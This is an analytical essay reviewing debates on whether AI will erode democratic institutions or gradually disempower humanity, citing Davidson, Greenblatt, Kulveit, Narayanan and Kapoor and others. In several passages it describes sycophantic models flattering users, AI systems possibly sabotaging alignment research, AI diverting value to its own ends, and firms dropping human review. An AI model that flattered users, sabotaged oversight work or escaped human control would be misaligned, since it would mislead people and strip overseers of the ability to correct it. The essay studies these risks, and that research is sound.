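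Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace this sort of behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what scores well. A rater can easily check an answer about the capital of Peru. But when a user argues that immigration is ruining his town, there is no single correct reply to check against, so the rater judges whether the reply seems helpful, and agreeable replies often do. OpenAI could withdraw the update, but it still had reasons to train models that people enjoy talking to.

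Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that flattering models would harm a democracy only if assistants displaced sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory and personalisation became common, and companies cared more about keeping users than correcting them.

Whether alignment is to blame is also debatable. A model that tells people what they want to hear looks badly aligned, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that less sycophantic training would help. Belief homogenisation is a better example of a trade-off. Training that steers a model away from answers people rate as unsafe or unhelpful tends to steer it away from unusual answers too. Developers can train for more variety, but they lose some consistency, and a tax office or a hospital may well prefer consistency.

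### When a government buys a model

Normative centralisation is the clearest case of successful alignment causing harm. A small country's labour ministry might buy access to a foreign model to draft policy papers, because the country can't train a comparable model itself. The model would closely follow a document its developer wrote, usually called a constitution or model spec, that covers what the model should refuse, how it should handle sensitive topics and what values it should apply.

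In a hypothetical case, a minister asks an AI model for ways to deal with a transport strike. The model suggests four, describes one as extreme, and leaves out a fifth that is part of ordinary politics in that country. An official edits the briefing paper, and the cabinet picks one of the three options that look respectable. Nobody has deceived the cabinet, and the model has done what its developer specified. But the people who wrote the model's constitution, whom the country's voters cannot remove, have influenced which policies the cabinet regards as reasonable.

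Countries already depend on foreign infrastructure, and a state that loses access to SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, knows that someone is putting pressure on it. Governments that depend on AI can face the same open pressure over chips and cloud computing. The influence of a model's values is harder to notice because they come with the product. A ministry that adopts a model to draft documents may never notice that the drafts reflect a particular view about strikes. This can happen without the developer intending any influence.

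How much this matters depends on what the buyer does with the model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that constitutions change under political and commercial pressure, and that customers can often adjust a model through instructions or further training. A country can also run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and several of these come close to the best closed models. One capable country could adapt such a model for neighbours that share its language. But the chips come from a few suppliers, buyers tend to accept whatever is easiest to install, and somebody in the region still has to decide whose values the model should reflect. The problem is therefore worst for governments that lack either the technical skill to change the defaults or a political process for deciding what they should be.

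The developer's values may sometimes be better than the government's. If the ministry asked for a list of union members to arrest, most people would be glad if the model refused. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't say who should win in such cases. They object that a private company decides outside any democratic process, including in its home country. That description is fair, but removing the developer's values wouldn't necessarily help, since a model without them would obey whoever was in charge.

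### Harms that better alignment could reduce

Suppose a woman loses her disability benefit and appeals. If a caseworker made the decision, a tribunal can question him under oath, compare his answers with the file and punish him for lying. If an AI system made it, the tribunal may get a fluent explanation that may not reflect how the system reached its decision, and the tribunal has no reliable way to cross-examine the system.

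Alignment research could help by developing methods for making a model's stated reasoning match its actual computation, which would give the tribunal something to examine. Officials could also rerun the case with one fact changed, such as the woman's address, and see whether the result changed.

Two difficulties would remain even if this research made AI models easy to interpret. An AI system can decide millions of cases, compared with the hundreds a caseworker handles, and that is far more than tribunals could review. AI could do some of the reviewing, but at some point a person has to understand and trust the AI reviewer. The supplier might also cite trade secrecy and refuse to let the tribunal inspect the model.

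Human officials can be opaque too, and many caseworkers act on a hunch and write up the reasons later. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this, but they think AI is different because it combines unverifiable reasons, huge volume and legal secrecy, any one of which institutions might manage on its own.

### Expertise, decisions and human ties

Two law professors at Boston University, Hartzog and Silbey (2026), take a bleaker view in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press. According to a summary by Hendrix (2026) in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI does this damage mostly when it works as intended. Hartzog and Silbey base their argument on affordances, the properties of an object that invite some uses and discourage others, as a mug invites people to lift it. They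 argue that AI invites people to hand over work they ought to do themselves, and that it is unrealistic to expect busy people to keep resisting.

The handover first affects expertise. An experienced official who trains her successor passes on much that nobody wrote down, and the successor adapts it to new circumstances. If AI does the job well, people stop practising it and no longer pass on this knowledge. If AI does it badly, people must spend time finding and fixing the mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution is worse off in both cases. No performance by an AI system, good or bad, could count against this argument. The claim that people lose skills is easier to test.

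Decision-making suffers because software hides rules that people could once argue about. When an insurer's AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may find out only that she has to pay more. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions learn which of their rules are bad from such arguments and from individuals who refuse to comply. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. They also claim that AI systems rarely produce original ideas, but this is outdated, since AI systems proved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Their point about Petrov still holds, because it concerns taking a personal risk to defy an order.

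The third loss is human ties. Hartzog and Silbey draw on *Bowling Alone*, in which the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans' withdrawal from clubs and committees had eroded the trust that lets strangers cooperate. AI can help people write complaints, but settling a complaint takes people willing to sit in a room together. They also cite a workplace survey of people who had received shoddy AI-generated work from a colleague, in which 54% thought the colleague less creative and 42% thought the colleague less trustworthy. The survey is weak support, because people presumably also think less of colleagues who send them shoddy work done without AI.

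In the benefits office, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would worry mostly about the queue and the unexplained decisions. Hartzog and Silbey would worry about the clerks, who no longer learn the job from one another or have the standing to object to a bad rule. The two accounts can fit together, because using AI to clear the queue may be what puts the clerks in that position.

They disagree more about what anyone can do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that AI *can* cause these harms and propose remedies such as contracts with several suppliers and detailed records of automated decisions. Hartzog and Silbey, whose definition of AI also includes facial recognition and content moderation, say that even the best uses do substantial harm. They consider ethics principles, consent and risk management inadequate and want outright bans on some practices, including facial recognition surveillance.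 Their remedies are still milder than their diagnosis. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog discussed this tension in a 2026 podcast, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, along with the case for tools built for particular institutions. If such tools can work, the threat comes more from careless use of general-purpose AI than from AI as such.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says their baseline seems to be institutions as they ought to be. For instance, many people who use a chatbot for legal advice would otherwise have no lawyer, so comparing the chatbot with a competent lawyer is misleading.

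Paul Horwitz, reviewing the exchange for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend one another's work, reads it as a disagreement about caution. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits case by case, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as saying that the possible loss is too severe and irreversible for that. Horwitz also thinks the decline began before AI. He mentions the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters objected to how James Bennet was running the opinion section, a separate department, and the publisher gave way. On this view, AI is speeding up a decline that was already under way, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of the damage since AI arrived to AI.

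Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time and need fixing, but they don't think AI is the way to fix them. When they revised their abstract in June 2026, months after Perlman's reply, they kept the phrase "death sentence".

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the more modest claim that AI can intensify existing inequalities by changing the economics of participation and oversight. It isn't obvious that AI will do this. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps good and bad actors alike to pursue the goals they already had, and gives the example of a candidate who can't afford advertisements or campaign staff. Easier drafting should likewise help people who never had a lawyer or a lobbyist. The inequality comes later, when swamped offices put up barriers that the well-resourced can get past.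 This is a reasonable forecast of how officials will respond, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't document AI causing it.

Many people feared that social media algorithms would trap users in filter bubbles, sealed off from opposing views. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that these fears were overstated, since algorithms had little effect compared with other factors and people's online contacts turned out to be less politically segregated than their face-to-face ones. They think chatbots are different because a chatbot answers a person's specific doubts, adapts to what that person values and can build on months of earlier conversations, which makes it more like a persuasive friend than a newspaper. But they grant that an assistant could also change its user's mind by presenting opposing arguments in terms the user would find compelling. They expect commercial incentives to favour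 agreement with the user, but this is a prediction about companies and doesn't follow from the technology.

In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson recalls how observers braced for generative AI's impact on the 2024 elections, and argues that attention should now turn to slower risks, such as concentrated wealth and power that leave only the façade of democracy. These slower risks may well be more serious, but they are also harder to disprove, because no single event like an election can show that they haven't materialized.

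A list of mechanisms doesn't show how large their effects are or whether they add up, and this is the biggest gap. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven are already visible to varying degrees, but several of their examples had little or nothing to do with current AI. People sent the flood of requests to Maricopa County. A fake video of President Zelenskyy calling on Ukrainians to surrender, which they use to show how much effort rebuttal takes, dates from March 2022, before AI generators were widely available, as they acknowledge. Such cases show that institutions are vulnerable, but not that AI has already weakened them much. The list is also deliberately one-sided. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) covers AI's possible contributions to democracy as well as its risks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that easier participation may make new kinds of institution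 possible, but they concentrate on failure.

Proponents of this view treat the size of the effect as an open question. They want to know, for example, how many submissions it takes before officials can no longer pick out useful information, and how much harder it is to correct a false belief after a chatbot has agreed with it for months. They propose studying this with simulations in which AI agents play the citizens. The agents would have the biases of their underlying models, so researchers would still need to check the results against real offices.

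## The view that aligning individual models would largely prevent it

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that several institutional harms would remain even if models were well behaved. Other researchers think alignment would largely prevent the larger harm of humanity permanently losing control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* soon after its publication. If developers can make each AI system do what the people directing it intend, at little extra cost, he doubts that people could drift into losing control, because they would ask their AI systems where things were heading and refuse arrangements that would strip them of power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reached much the same conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

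Neither of them expects everything to go well. Greenblatt thinks AI could still bring a very unequal distribution of power, a badly informed public and wars with enormous death tolls, but he doesn't see how these would cause all humans to lose control. The argument also has little bearing on the overloaded benefits office, where honest and helpful models cause the queue.

### Where does the money go?

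The argument goes back at least to 2021, when Christiano replied to Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's story, automated companies trade mostly with one another until they no longer serve anybody. Christiano argued that competition explains why these companies produce and reinvest a lot, but not why their shareholders never receive the proceeds. A company run by aligned AI would automate as fully as its rivals, join the same trade network and produce just as efficiently, and it would then pay its owners. If the whole system were heading for disaster, an aligned AI chief executive could also warn the board.

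Critch answered that the board would already have told the system to stop checking in, because the meetings made the company slow. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch regards this automated chief executive as highly aligned because it is following instructions, while Christiano regards it as plainly misaligned. To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

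They also disagreed about how much caring about people puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Suppose investors on average reinvest 99% of their returns, and one woman reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share would have fallen by about half. A simple model in which wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested gives a smaller loss of about 31%, since 10,000 to the power −0.04/0.99 is roughly 0.69. Either way, she is thousands of times richer than before, and more ruthless investors displace her only very slowly. The calculation assumes that nobody takes her property by force, and Christiano named war and insecure property rights as the more obvious dangers.

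Carl Shulman, who had doubted in 2019 that a half-controlled state could last, argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that honest advisers would tell their leaders the alternative was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He thought this warning would motivate them more like the threat of nuclear war than like climate change. He acknowledged that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that the situation would change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less reassured, and put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

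### Davidson's estimate

Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will own capital, which AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more of them, and governments could tax anything above that cost at more than 50%. AI may also produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects people with money to still decide what sells. He also expects people whose tastes ruin them to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing.

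Greenblatt's argument about the state depends on only a few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies. For all of humanity to lose power, these people would have to compete so hard that they destroyed their own position, even while truthful and extremely capable AI assistants told them what they were doing. He adds that they wouldn't need to cooperate to avoid this. Each shareholder or minister will vote to keep his own power, and this ordinary selfishness should leave at least some humans in control.

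Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He can imagine everyone losing power even if technical alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess comes from rough notes that took him a couple of days, and he gives no absolute probabilities with it. The description of *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Davidson, reports his estimate of AI-enabled coups as 10% over 30 years. Coups are only one way in which power could become concentrated, so dividing that estimate by ten wouldn't give his probability of everyone losing power.

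Davidson also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas people could study a gradual process as it unfolded, with better AI to help them. This assumes they could still act on what they learned.

### Can AI stay partly aligned?

Davidson thinks the gradual disempowerment argument is most distinctive if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. He doubts that this state would last. Developers would have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. If those systems were aligned enough to make real progress, their successors would be better aligned and make more progress. If they weren't, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar problem of AI that seeks power. So he expects AI to end up either very well aligned or dangerously misaligned,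 though he admits that an intermediate state might persist.

Greenblatt makes a related point about the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In his example, two companies race to build the most powerful AI. One doesn't mind if its AI ends up in control, and the other wants people to keep control. The careful company's lead is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, it wins about half the time. If not, it spends a month on alignment, which works with probability one half, and it wins the race only if it was more than a month ahead:

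2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The company's chance of winning the race falls by a factor of three, from 1/2 to 1/6, but Greenblatt thinks it would face this disadvantage only once. A critic in the discussion expected the disadvantage to recur, because establishing that a new system was safe would always be expensive and some competitors would always skip the checks. A company that had to win three such races in a row would succeed with probability 1/216, compared with 1/8 if alignment put it at no disadvantage.

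*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that alignment, once achieved, would sustain itself. In its model, natural selection can favour aligned AI if people preferentially restore aligned systems after failures. This works only while AI depends on people for repairs and people keep prioritising aligned systems. As AI becomes more autonomous, it depends less on people, and each person is tempted to leave the work of telling good systems from bad to others. The model doesn't include large numbers of AI alignment researchers, so it doesn't refute Davidson, but it shows that partial success could decay as well as build on itself.

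Davidson tried to construct the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies lead in AI and hundreds more adapt their models. Customers like systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell fewer truthful ones. People adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing, including the belief that AI deserves to inherit the world. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends. Davidson considers this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects fewer companies and easier coordination.

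### Handing decisions to AI

Davidson objects to the assumption that people lose something whenever AI takes over their decisions. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If aligned AI could govern better and had better motives, he thinks insisting on human decisions could be a grave mistake, rather like letting a ten-year-old make them. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people and are the ones people would have wanted.

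Duvenaud told Wiblin that he wants something like existing humans to decide what happens to the future, so that competition doesn't lead to an outcome nobody endorses. People would then be free to fill the universe with other kinds of beings if they chose to. His position is closer to Davidson's than it looks, since he also expects machine advisers to improve government in the short run. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate still controls her life, provided she can recover and find another surgeon afterwards. Davidson's argument is strong when people can take back control in this way. When they can't, the outcome depends on whether the AI was aligned to begin with and stays aligned.

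### What "aligned" would have to mean

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the objection only works if "aligned" means something very demanding. He thinks humanity could still lose control even if AI systems everywhere did what their developers want and approve of, and resolved conflicts between those wishes in ways that aren't egregiously bad. He agrees that the danger goes away if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want on reflection, or solves AI safety generally. Davidson answered that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so their disagreement is not only about the definition of "aligned".

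Kulveit's main reason is that governments and companies, more than individuals, will deploy the most important systems. He expects these systems to serve their institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge. A chief executive or prime minister already spends much of her time doing what the organisation requires. If a government's AI is aligned with the state as a whole, Kulveit expects officials to end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it is aligned with the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

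Kulveit also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. British customs officers have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer has much say in how it is spent. Duvenaud also uses kings as an example, but another participant pointed out that English kings lost power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown, which looks more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The participant conceded that persuasion played some part, since aristocrats read brilliant commoners who argued for giving power to the people.

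Davidson claimed that rich consumers would control culture. Kulveit objected that culture forms consumers' preferences, and that anonymous accounts run by poorly paid people abroad already influence some very wealthy Americans. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf expected the owners to be companies competing for clicks, in which case ownership might not help much.

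### The conservation of wisdom

Truthful advice is useful only to people who ask for it and act on it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. People want to avoid disaster, but they also want to keep their cherished beliefs, please their friends and not think too hard about unpleasant subjects. An AI can respect all these wishes as far as possible and its user can still end up in disaster. So a bad outcome doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned, though Byrnes thinks Christiano sometimes argues as if it did.

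Developers could build AI that prioritizes what people would want on reflection. Byrnes thinks this would help, but the wisdom would come from the developers, and the system would be changing its users by design. People would no longer be fully in control, and developers would have to get the system right the first time. He also worries that unwise people decide which AI to build and buy. He presents both an optimistic and a pessimistic case and says he isn't sure what to think.

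One answer to Byrnes is that people who take good advice will keep their share of influence. If only 1% of humanity does, human influence over the future might fall by a factor of a hundred, but it wouldn't vanish, and that 1% could help everyone else. Byrnes replied that this doesn't work when nearly everyone has to take part. If half the relevant leaders let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty against reckless competition and the other half think the idea is stupid, the competition continues.

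### Two firms and an honest adviser

A game between two firms shows how good advice can fail even when everyone follows it. Each firm decides whether people should keep reviewing its AI's decisions. The payoffs are invented, and firm A's are listed first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An honest adviser tells firm A that both firms will each get 2 when they could each get 3. It also tells A to drop review, because A does better that way whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. B's adviser gives B the same advice, so both firms, fully informed, drop review and end up worse off than if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and cleverer or more loyal advisers wouldn't change the result.

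A binding agreement gets both firms out of the trap. If the advisers can arrange a contract under which neither firm may drop review unless the other does, each firm gets 3 with the contract and 2 without it, so both advisers recommend signing. A penalty of more than 1 for dropping review would have the same effect. Each firm would pay up to 1 for such an arrangement, so if negotiating and enforcing it costs each of them more than that, they stay in the trap. One of Kulveit's co-authors made this cost the main question in his reply to Greenblatt. Critch mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle, since it restricts deals between competitors.

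The firms might also cooperate without a contract if they meet repeatedly, as Davidson expects rival leaders to do. Suppose each firm keeps review until it catches the other dropping it, and then drops it for good. Let *d* be how much a firm values profit next year relative to the same profit this year. Keeping review forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), and dropping it now is worth 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*), so cooperation is at least as profitable if *d* is at least 0.5. Most firms are that patient. But if a firm takes five years to discover that its rival has dropped review, *d* has to be at least 0.87. Cooperation depends heavily on how quickly firms can check on each other.

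Christiano would probably object to the payoffs. If the AI is really aligned, human review may be little more than a delay, and each firm might get 4 when both drop it. Then there is no dilemma and the owners lose nothing. The game describes a danger only if dropping review deprives the owners of something they value, such as the chance to notice that the AI isn't doing what they want.

### Do smarter parties cooperate better?

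Kulveit's co-author said his view would depend on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined states in an arms race, each with an extremely capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might rush to make threats and commitments before their rivals could. States with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of eventually losing their power.

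There are good reasons to hope that aligned AI would help people cooperate. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued in reply to Critch that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better, and that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to change if they thought others might do the same. A truthful AI could also make more credible promises than a politician can. But Davidson, arguing against his own view, described how verification might fail. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect the other's training data and code. The second country won't allow this because the inspecting AI might pass secrets home, and the second country can't rule that out without inspecting that AI first. Großmann cites a 2026 statement by Anthropic that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual systems.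 That counts against assuming that alignment automatically produces cooperation, but not against training systems to cooperate.

### Is it just power concentration?

Greenblatt and Davidson accept that most people could lose their influence. Alignment may even make this easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people directing it even if those goals were malicious, and that such people could take control of humanity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, concentrated power would leave the vast majority of people with no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives. It may not matter much to them whether a few dozen people are in charge or none.

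Whether people seize power deliberately or gain it gradually affects which remedies would work. Laws against coups and against secret loyalties in AI systems make sense if the danger comes from people grabbing power, but they would do little about power that shifts through ordinary hiring and investment. Davidson agrees that elites might become dominant without plotting to, just by letting competition run its course. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual processes deserve attention alongside deliberate power grabs. The objection therefore narrows the claim about who loses, but doesn't refute much of the proposed mechanism.

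The concentration of power in a few people's hands might also be only temporary. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested to Davidson that powerful people could knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does what it wants with what they own. If enough of them accepted, the rest would face pressure to do the same to keep up.

### What each side would have to show

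Those who rely on alignment have to show that companies would keep offering truthful advisers to customers who prefer flattery, and that enough influential people would listen. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, which is evidence of the pressure to flatter, although the company later withdrew the update. They also have to show that the alignment tax shrinks as AI improves, and that rivals can check each other's systems without revealing their secrets.

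Kulveit and colleagues should give their critics a more concrete story. One commenter said even a caricature would do, as long as every step was plausible and it ended with AI systems in power instead of shareholders or dictators. The story would have to show which decisions lead well-advised owners to give up control, what they gain, and why they can't reverse those decisions later. The hundred-year bargain is the closest anyone in these exchanges came to such a story. But people who expect advanced medicine to keep them alive far longer than a century have much less reason to accept it, as Davidson observed of similar trades.

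## The view that institutions will adapt and AI can improve them

Davidson and Greenblatt expect people to notice a drift because honest AI advisers would warn them. People have also responded to earlier technologies without such advisers, by regulating them, striking against them or reorganising work around them. Supporters of the most hopeful position in the debate start from that record and argue that AI will spread slowly enough for societies to adjust, and that it can improve how people make decisions together.

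### A technology that takes decades to spread

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout. A new AI method has no economic effect until somebody builds a product with it, people choose to use the product, and organisations change how they work. Each of these steps has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

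Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity barely appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed workers.

They expect the limits to be tightest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because developers had to make each stage safe before expanding to the next. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg describes how Waymo began its driverless taxi service in a sunny Phoenix suburb with new roads laid out on a grid. By June 2026, its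 cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

Skorburg also explains why a system can score high on a test and still be unfit for work. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴), but on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In a test based on actual tax work, the leading models answered correctly on 78% of single attempts, but were right five times in a row only 29% of the time. Since 0.78⁵ is also about 0.29, the errors look close to random. If the models had failed only on a fixed set of hard returns, the five-attempt figure would have stayed near 78%, and an accountant could have handled those returns herself and left the rest to the model.

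All this gives people time, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it will also leave them with work to do. Once machines can do a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move on to others, so AI may never be able to do everything worth paying for. This doesn't quite answer the gradual disempowerment argument, because in Restrepo's model people also keep working and keep their wages while their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

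Slow diffusion is less comforting when individuals adopt AI faster than organisations do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a criminal can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to reorganise. A resident can likewise use AI to write to her town about a bypass without waiting for the town to adapt. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor discount this figure because many people use it only lightly, but light use is enough to draft one letter a year. The planning office may need years to change how it reads those letters, and in this case that slowness causes the problem.

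### Keeping people in control

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a loss of control into two steps, in which capable AI systems first acquire power and then use it against people's interests. Alignment research mostly addresses the second step, and they would rather prevent the first. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or a firm that required approval would lose to a less careful rival. They favour measures that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, making actions reversible, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that the systems do it.

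Some evidence suggests that firms work this way now. Skorburg cites a study of over a hundred people who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the deployed agents the researchers could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and three-quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to check the work. The teams chose these limits because they needed reliability, so they may loosen them as reliability improves. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors acknowledged in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* mounting evidence that agents were working for very long periods on some kinds of task with little or no human help.

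Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to provide much of the pressure to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. For example, Cruise, a driverless taxi company that expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Where markets failed in the past, as with exploding steamboats and filthy meatpacking plants, governments made companies pay for the harm.

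Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as an exception. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the contrast with cars to how easily people can trace an injury to a product. A car crash leaves a wreck and a police report, but there is no comparable evidence when a town hall gradually loses touch with its residents. By this reasoning, the pressures that made cars safe will be weak for most of the harms that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe.

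Narayanan and Kapoor also set military AI aside because they think it needs separate analysis. Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state relies heavily on automated soldiers and police, so there is little direct debate between the two sides on that subject. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't try to predict what follows the world of advanced but controllable AI they describe. They compare such an attempt to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

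### Resilience, and who has to provide it

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Their proposals include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, shielding whistleblowers and building early warning systems. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, partly because this would concentrate power.

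Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentrated power, lost trust and democratic backsliding among the likely harms of AI. They say these matter far more than a catastrophic AI takeover if AI is a normal technology. They disagree with Kasirzadeh mainly because they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

Their later writing puts more weight on these harms and on the need for reform. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they regretted not having made clear that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant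 in responses to AI*, writing that institutions are a source of stability but "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". This is close to what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe, though the two groups still disagree about whether the reforms will come in time.

The pace of AI progress makes it harder for institutions to adapt. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, but by July 2026 Narayanan was telling his audience that AI capabilities were advancing very rapidly in both software and AI research, and that their profession was the first to face the question of how to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by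 leading agents. In May 2026 they also noted that American unemployment was below 5%, with employment and wages rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. But this evidence is early. As *AI is not normal technology* argues, gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

Resilience also depends on the working government it is supposed to protect. Legislators have to pass laws and fund them, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to warn schools and hospitals about new threats. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated procedure and veto points. AI could make this existing problem worse. An agency that can't find out what residents want may also be slow to notice that its consultations have stopped working. This objection is strongest if every way of catching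 such failures weakens at once, because otherwise a court or newspaper can still expose what the agency missed.

Skorburg draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same slow diffusion. He agrees that unreliable AI is unlikely to seize power, because a takeover would require it to work reliably for months against opposition. But he thinks most ways of making AI reliable involve rebuilding human work around it, and he worries most about handovers that people can't easily reverse. The reorganisation that slows AI's adoption may also make it hard to remove. Once an owner had rearranged his factory for electricity and retrained his staff, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding the factory again.

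### Would people let it happen?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička takes the argument about human responses furthest in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He reads *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario as stories in which a passive society slides into catastrophe. He says the feedback in them only ever makes things worse, and hardly anybody organises, strikes or revolts. He doubts this because workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

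Jedlička's central idea is that expectations about a technology can change society before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because customers believe it will, but a prediction of AI takeover could alarm enough people that they prevent it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

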